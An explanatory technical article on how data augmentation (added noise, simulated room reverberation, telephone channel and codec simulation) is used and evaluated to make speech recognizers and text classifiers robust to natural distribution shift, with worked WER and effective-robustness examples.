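# Data augmentation for robustness to natural shift in speech and text models

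## Natural shift, data augmentation and how robustness is measured

Speech recognizers turn recorded speech into transcripts, and text classifiers sort pieces of writing into categories, such as favorable and unfavorable reviews. Both kinds of model learn from examples paired with the right answer, called the label, which for a recognizer is the correct transcript. Developers usually test the models on held-back examples from the same source. In real use, people speak in different rooms, through different microphones and with different accents, or write about different topics in a different style, and the models make more mistakes. A difference like this between training data and real use is called a natural shift if no attacker designed it. Developers commonly prepare for natural shift with data augmentation, which means altering copies of the training examples, for instance by mixing noise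 into a recording or replacing words in a sentence, and training on the altered copies with the original labels.

### Kinds of natural shift

Some shifts come from the surroundings, as when someone dictates in a tiled kitchen with the fan running and the microphone picks up noise and echo. Channel shifts come from the equipment between speaker and model. When a customer phones a bank, for example, the line's codec, the program that compresses speech for transmission, discards the high frequencies. Accent and speaker shifts come from the person, as when a model trained on American adults is used by a Glaswegian or a six-year-old. Subject domain is what people talk or write about, and a recognizer trained on news broadcasts may have to transcribe drug names in a clinic. Register is how formally people speak or write, and a classifier trained on newspaper reviews may have to sort text messages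 full of slang.

Apart from those in room and microphone, the same differences occur in text. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) lists grammar errors, dialects, speakers and new domains among the natural shifts in text. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) gives news and fiction as an example of two domains with systematically different properties.

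An attacker searches for the change to an input that most damages a model's output. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) includes such an attack, a faint added sound computed to make a speech recognizer mistranscribe as badly as possible. Natural shift involves no such search, so it produces the errors of ordinary use rather than the worst errors anyone can find.

### What a recognizer takes in, and how to count its errors

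Most recognizers work from a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy over time and frequency. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical way to compute one, used for OpenAI's recognizer Whisper. The audio has 16,000 measurements per second. Software cuts these into overlapping windows 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. It then pools the frequencies into 80 bands, narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as people hear pitch, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Ten seconds of speech becomes a grid of 80 rows and about 1,000 columns.

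Several shifts are visible on this grid. Steady noise fills the quiet cells, and echo smears each sound along the time axis. A telephone line empties the upper rows because audio sampled 8,000 times a second carries no reliable information above 4,000 hertz (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, 2021).

The usual measure of a recognizer's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript:

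WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says the ten words "please send the signed contract to my office on Monday", and the recognizer returns "please send the signed contact to my office Monday". It has substituted one word and deleted another, so its WER is 2/10, or 20%. If augmentation reduces the WER on a whole test set from 20% to 15%, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points and the relative reduction is 25%, since 5 is a quarter of 20. A fall from 4% to 3% is also a 25% relative reduction, but an absolute reduction of only 1 percentage point.

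WER can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of words that nobody spoke. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted short stretches of noise into conversational Japanese and measured an average character error rate of 138.7% across seven recognizers. Character error rate is calculated like WER, but with characters in place of words. Formatting can also distort WER. When Radford and colleagues standardized spelling and punctuation before scoring, WER fell by up to half on several datasets, usually because of quirks in the reference transcripts. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy on a new dataset can therefore come from differences in how transcribers write things down.

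Even so, accuracy drops a lot under natural shift. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a recognizer on 960 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech, the standard research collection. Without a separate language model, its WER was 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings, 13.0% on TED talks, 27.6% on telephone conversations from Switchboard and 79.6% on CHiME-6, which contains conversations recorded in people's homes by distant microphones. Switchboard differs from audiobooks in channel, speakers, subject and register, so its higher WER cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

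To separate the causes, Tay and colleagues changed one condition at a time. Their seven recognizers averaged 4.1% WER on English sentences read aloud, 9.5% after simulated room echo, 15.8% with the microphone far from the speaker, and 10.4% through a landline codec. On English child speech, the best of the seven had a WER of 18.2%, while on older English speakers none exceeded 2.9%. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, so most of the speech was still intelligible. Error rates also differ between groups of adults. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for real-world shifts, cites earlier findings that recognizers make more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers, and more for speakers of some dialects.

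### The augmented training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model f until its average loss over the training examples is small. The loss is a number that grows as the output f(x) for an input x departs from the label y. Augmented training puts a random transformation t between the example and the model, and minimizes

E[ loss( f(t(x)), y ) ]

where E stands for the average over examples (x, y) and over transformations t. If the augmentation is background noise, choosing t means choosing a noise recording and a volume. Averaging over every possible t would take too long, so the training program usually draws a fresh one each time an example comes up. Over many passes the model receives many versions of the same sentence, all with one transcript.

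The formula leaves the label y unchanged, which is safe only if y is still correct for t(x). This condition is called label preservation. Noise from a fan does not change the correct transcript of a spoken sentence unless it drowns out the words, but replacing one word in a favorable review can make it unfavorable.

The objective also assumes that the transformations resemble the shift to come. Transforming the examples creates a new distribution of data, and *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) shows that the closer this distribution is to the real one, the closer the augmented loss is to the loss in real use. But *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding* (2025) points out that minimizing loss on the augmented population does not necessarily minimize it on the original one.

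How closely the added noise resembles real noise matters in practice. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) trained two speech models on the same 50 hours of English–Hindi data with different kinds of added noise. Gaussian noise, a featureless hiss that is the easiest kind to generate, prepared the models poorly for real environments. Pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, did better, and noise from a simulator of real surroundings did about as well as real recordings.

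A transformation can also remove information that helps the model. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied models that identify birds from their calls and must work with microphones absent from training. Gain and low-level hiss vary by microphone and have no real connection with the species. With only nine training microphones, they can still correlate with the species by accident, and more recordings from the same nine would not remove that correlation. Background insect noise also varies by microphone, but it indicates the habitat, which helps predict the species. The researchers therefore pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the simulated gain, which randomized the accidental cues and kept the useful ones. Models trained this way scored 37.8% on new microphones, against 31.8% for the best alternative.

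How strongly to transform the data is a separate choice. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data in terms of the largest change that the transformations can make to an input. Larger changes make the model less likely to memorize individual examples, but they also move the augmented data further from the original and introduce bias. The bound applies only to new data from the original source, so it accounts for the harm strong augmentation can do there but not for any benefit it may have when conditions change.

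### Why a better score at home is not robustness

Test data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and test data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. A lower word error rate (WER) on held-back audiobooks shows that a model fits audiobooks better, but it isn't evidence that the model is better at recognizing speech recorded in a kitchen or over the telephone. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a recognizer trained on the transcripts of LibriSpeech, an audiobook corpus. Both had a WER of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but on thirteen other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and the LibriSpeech model averaged 29.3%.

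A better score on a familiar benchmark may not mean better transcription. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, looked for places where the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a test set of European Parliament speeches, contradict the audio. The six recognizers with the lowest WER, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes. No recognizer with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%. When a generic synthetic voice read the same words, many of the recognizers more often transcribed what was said.

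Out-of-distribution accuracy on its own is not enough either, since models that do better at home tend to do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model that ends on 76% is more accurate under the shift, yet it lost 14 points where the other lost 5. To separate robustness from general quality they defined effective robustness:

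effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is the out-of-distribution accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy. To find it, researchers test many baseline models, which have had no special robustness training, plot their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy and fit a line. The points usually fall closer to a straight line after a logit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with ln(a/(1 − a)) and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted line as logit(β(a)) = w·logit(a) + b, with w and b estimated from the baseline models.

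Suppose the line predicts 76% accuracy under a shift for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, and 79% for a model with 92%. A developer adds augmentation to a 90% model that scored exactly 76% under the shift, and the new version reaches 92% in-distribution and 80% under the shift. The line predicts 3 of the 4 points gained under the shift, so effective robustness is 1 point. If augmentation had instead lowered in-distribution accuracy to 88%, where the line predicts 73%, and left accuracy under the shift at 76%, effective robustness would be 3 points even though the model was no better under the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in out-of-distribution accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and ask for both measures to be positive.

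The measure is also used beyond images. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies it to more than 350 models that answer questions about text, and Radford and colleagues use the idea for speech, with WER in place of accuracy. The measure is reliable only where the line predicts well, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that for some image shifts it predicts badly at low accuracies. For spoken commands, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) found that accuracy on clean speech correlated well with accuracy on noisy speech, but less well with accuracy on speech from other collections.

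Robustness is harder to compare between models with different training data. Shi and colleagues compared two groups of image models and found that either group could look more robust, depending on which group's training distribution the in-distribution test set matched. The same doubt applies to Whisper's comparison, because LibriSpeech is in-distribution for only one of the two recognizers. Whisper does have lower error on the other test sets, but how much of that counts as effective robustness is uncertain.

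### Synthetic and natural tests

Researchers can test robustness to shift by altering existing data or by collecting data that are already different. For example, they can mix café noise into audiobook recordings, which makes a synthetic test, or record people talking in a café, which makes a natural one. Shah and colleagues explain that the controlled alterations in synthetic tests let researchers identify a model's specific weakness. In Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves, poor microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation occur together, so a bad score does not show which of them the model handles badly.

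A robustness test may mislead if it alters the data in the same way as the augmentation. Baranger and Maison trained classifiers on one-second spoken commands, with and without added noise from vehicles and gunshots. The table gives the error rate of the best model in each setting.

| Test recordings | Trained on clean speech | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original commands, clean | 2.7% | 2.1% |
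| Same commands, noises used in training | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Same commands, new noises of the same types | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| Same commands, noises from an outside collection | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Matching words from Common Voice | 2.8% | 5.4% |

Noise training helped most against the noises used in training and somewhat less against unfamiliar ones. It nearly doubled the error on Common Voice, the natural test, even though it improved the score on clean in-distribution data. Someone who ran only the synthetic tests would have concluded that the training had worked. Taori and colleagues found similarly that, for image models, robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

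Computer-generated voices are an even riskier substitute. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children. They noticed that the synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem as the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate a recognizer's true WER as accurately as a synthetic test set does. For 507 Turkish sentences in a stock voice, that number was about 9 with the speech synthesizer XTTS-v2 and 56 with another, Chatterbox. Cloning each speaker's voice and imitating the original recording channel raised it to only 19 for XTTS-v2, but to 122 for Chatterbox. Those figures come from six recognizers. With nineteen, Chatterbox's number rose only from 66 to 70.

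Each natural test reflects one particular mixture of conditions, a weakness that using several tests partly remedies. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) measures how far other speech collections lie from LibriSpeech and finds that errors grow almost linearly with that distance. Likhomanenko and colleagues found that a recognizer's average WER over a large enough set of public benchmarks was a good guide to its performance on noisy real-world recordings, in this case videos from social media.

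## Adding noise and room reverberation to training speech

In 1987 Richard Lippmann, Edward Martin and Douglas Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wanted a word recognizer to work for people under stress or in loud noise, conditions in which nobody could train it. They trained one version on five normally spoken examples of each word. For another, they used what they called multi-style training, with one example in each of five styles: normal, fast, clear, loud, and with the pitch of a question. They tested both on normal speech and on six conditions that neither version had been trained on, including angry speech and speech during a demanding task. The average error rate was 20.7% with normal training and 9.8% with multi-style training. Multi-style training also reduced errors on normal speech. The two versions did about equally well on words from the first recording session, but the multi-style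 version did better on words from later sessions, because ordinary voices change from week to week.

Researchers also call this multi-condition training. They now usually create the varied conditions by computer, adding noise and reverberation (the echo of a room) to clean recordings. This lets them simulate how one recorded sentence would sound in thousands of rooms.

### From a close recording to a distant one

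A microphone several meters from the speaker makes what engineers call a far-field recording. It picks up the speech with its echoes, noises from particular spots, such as a television in the corner, and a general background such as air conditioning. In 2017 Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, wrote this as a sum:

x_r[t] = x[t] ∗ h_s[t] + Σ_i n_i[t] ∗ h_i[t] + d[t]

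Here x[t] is the clean speech at time step t, n_i[t] is a noise from a single point, d[t] is the background, and x_r[t] is the simulated recording. h_s and h_i are room impulse responses. A room impulse response is what a microphone would record if someone made a single sharp click in the room, which is the click itself, a few distinct echoes and then a dense, fading tail. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each sample of the speech with a copy of the impulse response, scaled by that sample, and adds up the copies. Each noise has its own impulse response because it comes from a different place.

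For each clean recording, the program of Ko and colleagues follows these steps:

1. Draw a room at random, draw one of that room's impulse responses for the speaker, and convolve the speech with it.
2. Decide at random whether to add point-source noises. If so, set their number in proportion to the length of the recording.
3. For each of these noises, draw a noise recording, another impulse response from the same room, a signal-to-noise ratio and a starting time. Convolve the noise with the impulse response, scale it and add it to the speech.
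4. Decide at random whether to add background noise. If so, draw a background recorded in the same room, scale it to a random signal-to-noise ratio and add it.

The transcript stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. The program picks an SNR of 20, 15, 10, 5 or 0 decibels with equal probability. At 0 decibels, the noise is as powerful as the speech.

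To reach a chosen SNR, the program multiplies the noise by an amplitude factor α. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the noise ends up with power α² · P_noise, and

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( P_speech / (α² · P_noise) )

α = √( P_speech / (P_noise · 10^(SNR/10)) )

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04, the noise has a power of 0.01 and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels. Then α = √(0.04 / (0.01 · 10)) = √0.4, or about 0.63. The scaled noise has a power of 0.004, which is a tenth of the speech power, or 10 decibels below it. For a target of 0 decibels, α would be 2.

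The measured signal-to-noise ratio depends on which stretch of audio the program averages over. If someone is silent for half of a recording, the average speech power is half the power while they are talking, so a nominal ratio of 10 decibels with steady noise is really 13 decibels during the words. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a test of recognizers on distant speech, avoids this by measuring speech and noise power only where someone is talking. It also measures them after adding the echo, because echo builds up differently in each room.

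### Simulating the room

Measuring an impulse response takes a loudspeaker, a microphone and access to the room. Szöke, Skácel and colleagues (2018), in *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset*, counted only 25 rooms in all the public collections they found. Developers therefore usually simulate rooms, most often with the image method, which treats the walls of a box-shaped room as mirrors. An echo off one wall arrives exactly as if it came straight from a copy of the speaker standing behind that wall. Echoes off several walls come from copies of copies. Kim, Misra and colleagues, in *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks*, give the formula that Google used to train the recognizer for its Google Home speaker:

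h[n] = Σ_i (r^(g_i) / d_i) · δ[n − ⌈d_i · f / c⌉]

The sum runs over the speaker and all the copies. For copy i, d_i is the distance to the microphone and g_i is the number of bounces. The reflection coefficient r is the fraction of amplitude left after each bounce, f is the number of samples per second, and c is the speed of sound. δ places a click at the sample when the sound arrives, with the sample number rounded up to a whole number. Suppose the speaker is 3 meters from the microphone, a one-bounce copy is 5 meters away, and r = 0.8. The direct sound has an amplitude of 1/3, or about 0.33. The echo has an amplitude of 0.8/5, or 0.16, and arrives about 6 milliseconds later. Google's simulator added up about 4,900 such clicks for each sound source.

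Real walls and furniture also scatter sound in all directions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving Reverberant Speech Training Using Diffuse Acoustic Simulation* that the image method leaves this out. The method also ignores obstacles between speaker and microphone. When Ko and colleagues simulated a real room from its recorded measurements, the result lacked the rich late reverberation of the real impulse response. Late reverberation gives recognizers the most trouble. According to Peddinti, Chen and colleagues in *JHU ASpIRE System*, neural networks cope well with reflections that arrive within 50 milliseconds. But sound in a typical office takes 200 to 1,000 milliseconds to die away, so each word runs into the ones after it.

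Tang and colleagues instead simulated reverberation by tracing sound along random paths and scattering part of its energy at every surface. They trained Chinese speech recognizers on about 1,500 hours of speech and tested them on real recordings from five rooms. Character accuracy was 31.2% after training on clean speech alone, 60.0% with added noise and reverberation simulated by the image method, and 61.5% with noise and the scattering simulator. Nearly all of the gain was therefore achieved with the image method and noise, and the more realistic simulator added only 1.5 points.

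Newer simulators also solve the wave equation at low frequencies, where sound bends around furniture and resonates between walls. In *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations*, Götz, Milo and colleagues (2026) used one to train a speech enhancer, a model that cleans up audio from six microphones before a recognizer transcribes it. They tested it on audiobook speech convolved with measured impulse responses. The recognizer's median WER was 30% lower (relative) than when the enhancer was trained on image-method rooms of random size and echo. When they gave the image method the same room sizes, positions and reverberation times as the detailed simulator, the advantage shrank to 16%, so much of the benefit came from choosing plausible rooms. The rest can't be attributed to wave physics alone, because the detailed simulations also included furniture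 and a more accurate model of the microphone array. The researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator.

For some tasks, making the room simulation more detailed helps little. *Influence of Geometrical Acoustic Simulator Complexity on a Trained Multisource Localizer* (2026) studies models that locate talkers. The largest improvement on measured data came from adding the first one or two bounces to an echo-free simulation. Adding a diffuse tail as well gave no systematic improvement. The simulator represents reflections as mirrored copies of the sound source, and shifting these copies at random by up to 10 meters did help even though it made the rooms physically impossible, so variety can evidently compensate for some lack of realism.

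### Results on real far-field recordings

Ko and colleagues trained speech recognizers on 300 hours of telephone conversations, which they expanded to 900 hours by changing the speed of the recordings. They tested the recognizers on ordinary telephone calls and on five hours of real far-field speech from ASpIRE, a US government challenge whose rooms and microphones differ from those in the training data. The table gives the word error rate (WER). The simulated rooms are 10 to 30 meters long and wide.

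| Training speech | Far-field (ASpIRE) | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 56.3% | 15.4% |
| Simulated reverberation only | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Clean + simulated reverberation | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| Clean + real reverberation | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| Clean + real reverberation + background noise | 35.9% | 15.2% |
| Clean + real reverberation + point-source noise | 34.7% | 15.1% |
| Clean + simulated reverberation + point-source noise | 34.9% | 15.0% |
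| Clean + both kinds of reverberation + point-source noise | 34.3% | 15.0% |

"Real reverberation" here means clean speech convolved with impulse responses measured in real rooms. Simulated reverberation alone lowered far-field WER by 17 points but raised telephone WER by 1 point. Mixing the clean recordings back in eliminated the telephone increase but raised WER on ASpIRE by about 1 point. The mixed training set was twice as large, but the models trained on it for half as many epochs, so extra training does not explain the improvement.

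Adding point-source noise also narrowed the gap between measured and simulated impulse responses. Measured responses did better by 1.8 points without the noise, but by only 0.2 points with it. The noise may mask the faint late echoes, where the two differ most, though Ko and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The gains persisted with more training speech. Starting from 1,700 hours of conversation, Ko and colleagues used simulated rooms and point-source noise to reduce WER on ASpIRE from 40.9% to 27.0%. Simulation helped even when real far-field training data was available. On meetings from the AMI collection, adding artificially reverberated headset recordings to real distant-microphone recordings lowered WER from 45.2% to 42.6%.

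Google applied the method at a much larger scale. Before Google Home went on sale, the company had few recordings of people talking to a device from across a room. Kim, Misra and colleagues therefore simulated about three million room configurations, with up to three noise sources, SNRs from 0 to 30 decibels and reverberation times of up to 900 milliseconds. They drew new rooms and noises for the 18,000 hours of training speech on every pass, so the model almost never received the same audio twice. For testing, they rerecorded 15 hours of voice searches on three devices in a room resembling a living room. Training with the simulator reduced WER on these recordings from between 48.7% and 56.3% to about 22%. In a test with added noise, WER fell from 76.0% to 34.8%. On the original, close recordings, it was 12.0% with or without simulated training data.

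Those gains are unusually large, partly because the developers tailored the simulation to the device. They gave the simulated microphones the same spacing as the real ones and chose room sizes and noise levels to suit the device's expected use. The simulation also took a lot of computation. Kim, Variani and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Implementation of the Room Simulator* that the original simulator accounted for about 80% of CPU use during training.

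Google also took its training labels from the clean version of each utterance. These recognizers learn which speech sound occupies each short slice of audio, and the slices are easier to label correctly before noise is added. Tang, Hsu and colleagues measured the effect in *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation*, using AMI meetings, where headset and distant microphones recorded the same speech. A recognizer trained on the distant recordings had a WER of 49.7% with labels from the distant audio and 46.6% with labels from the headset audio.

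### Real impulse responses and real distant speech

Other researchers found a more lasting advantage for measured impulse responses than Ko and colleagues did. Szöke and colleagues cite experiments by Ravanelli in which measured impulse responses gave a significantly lower WER than simulated ones, even when the simulated room matched the real one as closely as possible. In their own experiments, a limited number of real impulse responses, chosen to resemble the target room, worked about as well as a large number of artificial ones, and combining the two worked best. They suggest taking measurements especially where microphones are partly or fully hidden, which existing simulators handled poorly. They also cite Ravanelli's finding that variety across rooms matters more than variety within one, which favors measuring in more rooms over taking more measurements in each.

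An impulse response captures only reverberation, which is just one part of what makes distant speech hard to recognize. Tang, Hsu and colleagues trained a recognizer on AMI headset recordings and tested it on the distant microphone, where its WER was 70.3%. Adding copies with simulated reverberation, but no noise, lowered this to 63.3%, while adding real distant recordings instead lowered it to 45.3%. The simulated copies helped more on headset recordings with simulated reverberation, where WER fell from 59.3% to 43.7%, more than twice the reduction on real distant speech. The researchers inferred that reverberation might not be the main cause of the higher WER on distant speech. The model trained with simulated reverberation also did slightly worse on headset speech, with a WER of 28.7% against 27.4% without augmentation, even though its training set still included the clean recordings.

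A synthetic test in *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) shows the contrast between reverberation and noise more clearly. A recognizer's word error rate on 500 utterances was 7.7% with reverberation alone and 31.0% with white noise added at 10 to 15 decibels.

Gains are also real but partial in recent work with much stronger recognizers. In *LOTUSDIS*, Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues (2025) recorded unscripted Thai meetings on several microphones at once, from 12 centimeters to 10 meters away. They then fine-tuned a Thai version of Whisper on different parts of the data. For augmentation, they used measured impulse responses, air-conditioning noise and conversational noise.

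| Further training on | WER, near microphones | WER, distant microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Near microphone | 20.8% | 79.5% |
| Near microphone with added reverberation and noise | 20.2% | 65.4% |
| Microphone at 3 meters | 28.0% | 54.9% |
| All microphones | 21.6% | 49.5% |

Augmentation closed just under half of the gap on distant speech between training on the near microphone and training on all the microphones, without reducing performance on near speech. It did slightly better on distant speech than SpecAugment, which hides parts of the spectrogram. But the comparison favors the real recordings. All the meetings took place in one office, so the distant-microphone training data came from the same room and devices as the test data. Someone preparing a recognizer for unknown rooms could not collect such well-matched data.

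*RealClass* (2025) reports smaller effects for classroom speech. Training with simulated room impulse responses lowered WER by about 2 points, and training with babble noise, the sound of many voices at once, lowered it by about 3.

Cleaning up audio before recognition, instead of training on degraded speech, has had mixed results. In the AMI experiments, a network trained on pairs of distant and headset recordings reduced distant WER from 70.3% to 54.2%. This was a larger reduction than simulated reverberation gave, but the network needed real distant recordings for training. In the Thai meetings, a standard echo-removal program raised distant WER from 49.5% to 56.1% for the model trained on all microphones, and near WER from 21.6% to 35.9%. Tipaksorn and colleagues attribute the increases to distortions the program adds.

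Distant speech remains difficult for current recognizers, even though developers now routinely train them on simulated reverberation. In 2026, Saini and colleagues tested 15 leading systems on newly recorded sentences placed in simulated furnished rooms. The average word error rate (WER) was 4.4% for clean close speech, 10.1% in rooms with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 14 decibels, 20.5% at 8 to 12 decibels and 41.3% at 6 decibels or less. The tests were synthetic, and several of the researchers work for the simulator's maker. When they compared measured and simulated impulse responses from one real office, the WERs differed by 1.7 points on average, but by as much as 12.7 points for the least robust systems.

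### Where simulated noise and reverberation fall short

Augmentation prepares a recognizer for the disturbances its developers included. Peddinti and colleagues used 325 measured impulse responses in their ASpIRE system but had matching background recordings for only 51 of them. Their recognizer also received a short numerical summary of the speaker and surroundings. Excluding silences when computing this summary reduced WER by a relative 8.9%. They suspected that silence in the real rooms was too unlike the silence in their simulated training data. Training with added noise can even make a recognizer worse on natural recordings, as Baranger and Maison found for spoken commands.

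People also speak louder and often more clearly when it is noisy, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect. Lippmann, Martin and Paul considered this the main source of errors when a shielded microphone close to the mouth keeps most of the noise out. Adding noise to speech recorded in quiet does not reproduce this effect. Similarly, a single impulse response simulates a speaker who stands still. When Saini and colleagues made the simulated speaker walk around, average WER rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points, depending on the noise level.

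Overlapping talkers are a larger problem, because the interfering sound is also speech. On one device, Google's recognizer had a WER of 22.1% in quiet conditions and 44.8% when other people were talking, although simulation had reduced the second figure from 79.0%. In the Thai meetings, where nearly a third of the test speech overlapped, errors rose on every microphone, and rose most on the distant ones. The model dropped more words, and Tipaksorn and colleagues took this as a sign that it often failed to follow the speaker. Better simulation may help. In Götz and colleagues' results, the detailed simulator's advantage over random image-method rooms grew from about 2 points of WER without overlap to 8 points with 40% overlap.

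Finally, noise can make the words inaudible. Label preservation then fails, and the recognizer can match the transcript only by guessing from context. Some models are already prone to guessing. At the lowest SNRs, the smallest versions of Whisper had WERs above 100% because they repeated phrases and invented sentences. Saini and colleagues did not trace this to noisy training data, but inaudible training examples reward the same behavior. Ko and colleagues' algorithm can produce such examples by accident because it draws an SNR for each noise separately. Two simultaneous noises, each at an SNR of 0 decibels, together have twice the power of the speech, which lowers the overall SNR to −3 decibels. Google's simulator sets the SNR for the whole utterance and never goes below 0 decibels, but this SNR is an average, so a slamming door can still drown out one word in an otherwise clear recording.

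## Simulating telephone lines, codecs and combined recording faults

Room noise and echo change speech before it reaches the microphone, and the channel (the microphone, recording circuit and network) changes it further. Developers began simulating channels decades ago because real telephone speech was expensive to collect. An IBM patent, Brickman and Stanford's *Telephony channel simulator for speech recognition application* (1995), describes a series of alterations that make high-quality recordings suitable for training a telephone recognizer. Coianiz, Falavigna and colleagues (1999), in *Use of simulated data for robust telephone speech recognition*, reported improvements of 9% to 30% from a similar method, depending on how much real telephone data they had.

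### What a channel does to speech

A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it loses much of the energy of an "s". To simulate this band limiting, a program filters out the frequencies outside that range and resamples the audio to 8,000 samples per second. It then converts the audio back to the 16,000 samples per second that most recognizers expect, which doesn't restore the lost frequencies.

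*AMRConvNet* (2020) contrasts the speech codec G.711, which encodes the shape of the sound wave, with AMR, a codec for 2G mobile calls that relies on a model of speech. AMR uses 4.75 to 12.2 kilobits per second, against 64 for G.711, but it distorts speech in more complex ways. Developers usually simulate compression by encoding speech with the real codec and then decoding it. *Improving Noise Robustness of an End-to-End Neural Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, which appeared in 2020, describes training with AMR at a bit rate that the program picks at random for each utterance from the codec's five lowest.

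Clipping occurs when a sound is too loud for the equipment, which flattens the wave's peaks and so adds higher frequencies. *BUT Opensat 2019 Speech Recognition System* (2020) simulated walkie-talkie clipping by amplifying its training audio by up to 20 decibels (ten times the amplitude).

Mobile and internet calls send speech in short packets, and some never arrive. *A Study of Data Augmentation for ASR Robustness* simulates this by removing one to three consecutive 20-millisecond packets at random places until a chosen percentage is missing. Real receivers may fill a gap by repeating the last packet.

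Every microphone picks up some frequencies better than others, and a filter can imitate this. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) simulate speech played on one phone and recorded on another by adding hiss and filtering out low and high frequencies, because the sound has passed through a small loudspeaker and a second microphone.

### The order of the steps

A simulation that follows the path of a real call has these steps:

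1. Convolve the speech with a room impulse response and add the noise of the room.
2. Apply the microphone's filter, set the recording level and clip any peaks that are too high.
3. Remove the frequencies outside the telephone band and resample to 8,000 samples per second.
4. Compress the audio with a codec.
5. Drop some packets, then decode the rest.
6. Resample to the rate the recognizer expects.

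*A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing* (2021), which is about detecting fake voices, uses nearly the same sequence from the recording level onward. It also matches codecs to channels, for example G.711 to landlines and AMR to mobile calls.

Room echo and a microphone's frequency response are both convolutions, so applying them in either order gives the same result. Order does matter for clipping. Suppose a peak has a height of 1.5 and the equipment can't represent anything above 1. Clipping the peak and then halving the volume gives 0.5, but halving first gives 0.75, which is too low to be clipped.

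Applying these steps in the wrong order can also leave sounds in the training data that no telephone call contains. For example, clipping a 1,500-hertz tone creates a new component at 4,500 hertz. A telephone filter applied after the clipping removes this component, as a real line would, but one applied before the clipping leaves it in. Similarly, noise added after the codec keeps its high frequencies and lacks the codec's distortion.

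The order in which simulated faults are added should depend on where each fault arises. *TeleASR-Amharic* (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone channel by removing everything below 200 hertz and then adding a 50-hertz hum from the power supply. This order would be realistic for hum from recording equipment at the receiving end, but the line would have filtered out most hum from the caller's handset.

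Codecs can also delay the audio. This does not affect transcripts, but it makes word-timing labels wrong. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) found that MP3 compression of telephone audio shifted every recording by 138 milliseconds. His program therefore compares the audio before and after compression and removes the delay.

### From simulated codecs to real calls

Zolkepli tested telephone augmentation on simulated and real calls. He trained a version of Whisper to mark the start and end of each word in a known transcript, rather than to recognize the words. He sent half of the training clips through one of six simulated channels and added white noise to half of those. The table gives the average timing error.

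| Test speech | No telephone augmentation | Half of clips augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Read sentences, six channels used in training | 17.1 ms | 11.2 ms |
| Read sentences, two unfamiliar codecs | 17.6 ms | 12.2 ms |
| Real landline conversations | 24.5 ms | 23.2 ms |

Augmentation also reduced the error on codecs not used in training, probably because most of the damage came from the narrow frequency band, which all these channels share. Band limiting alone added 6.1 milliseconds to the error of the model trained without augmentation. On real calls, however, augmentation reduced the error by only 1.3 milliseconds.

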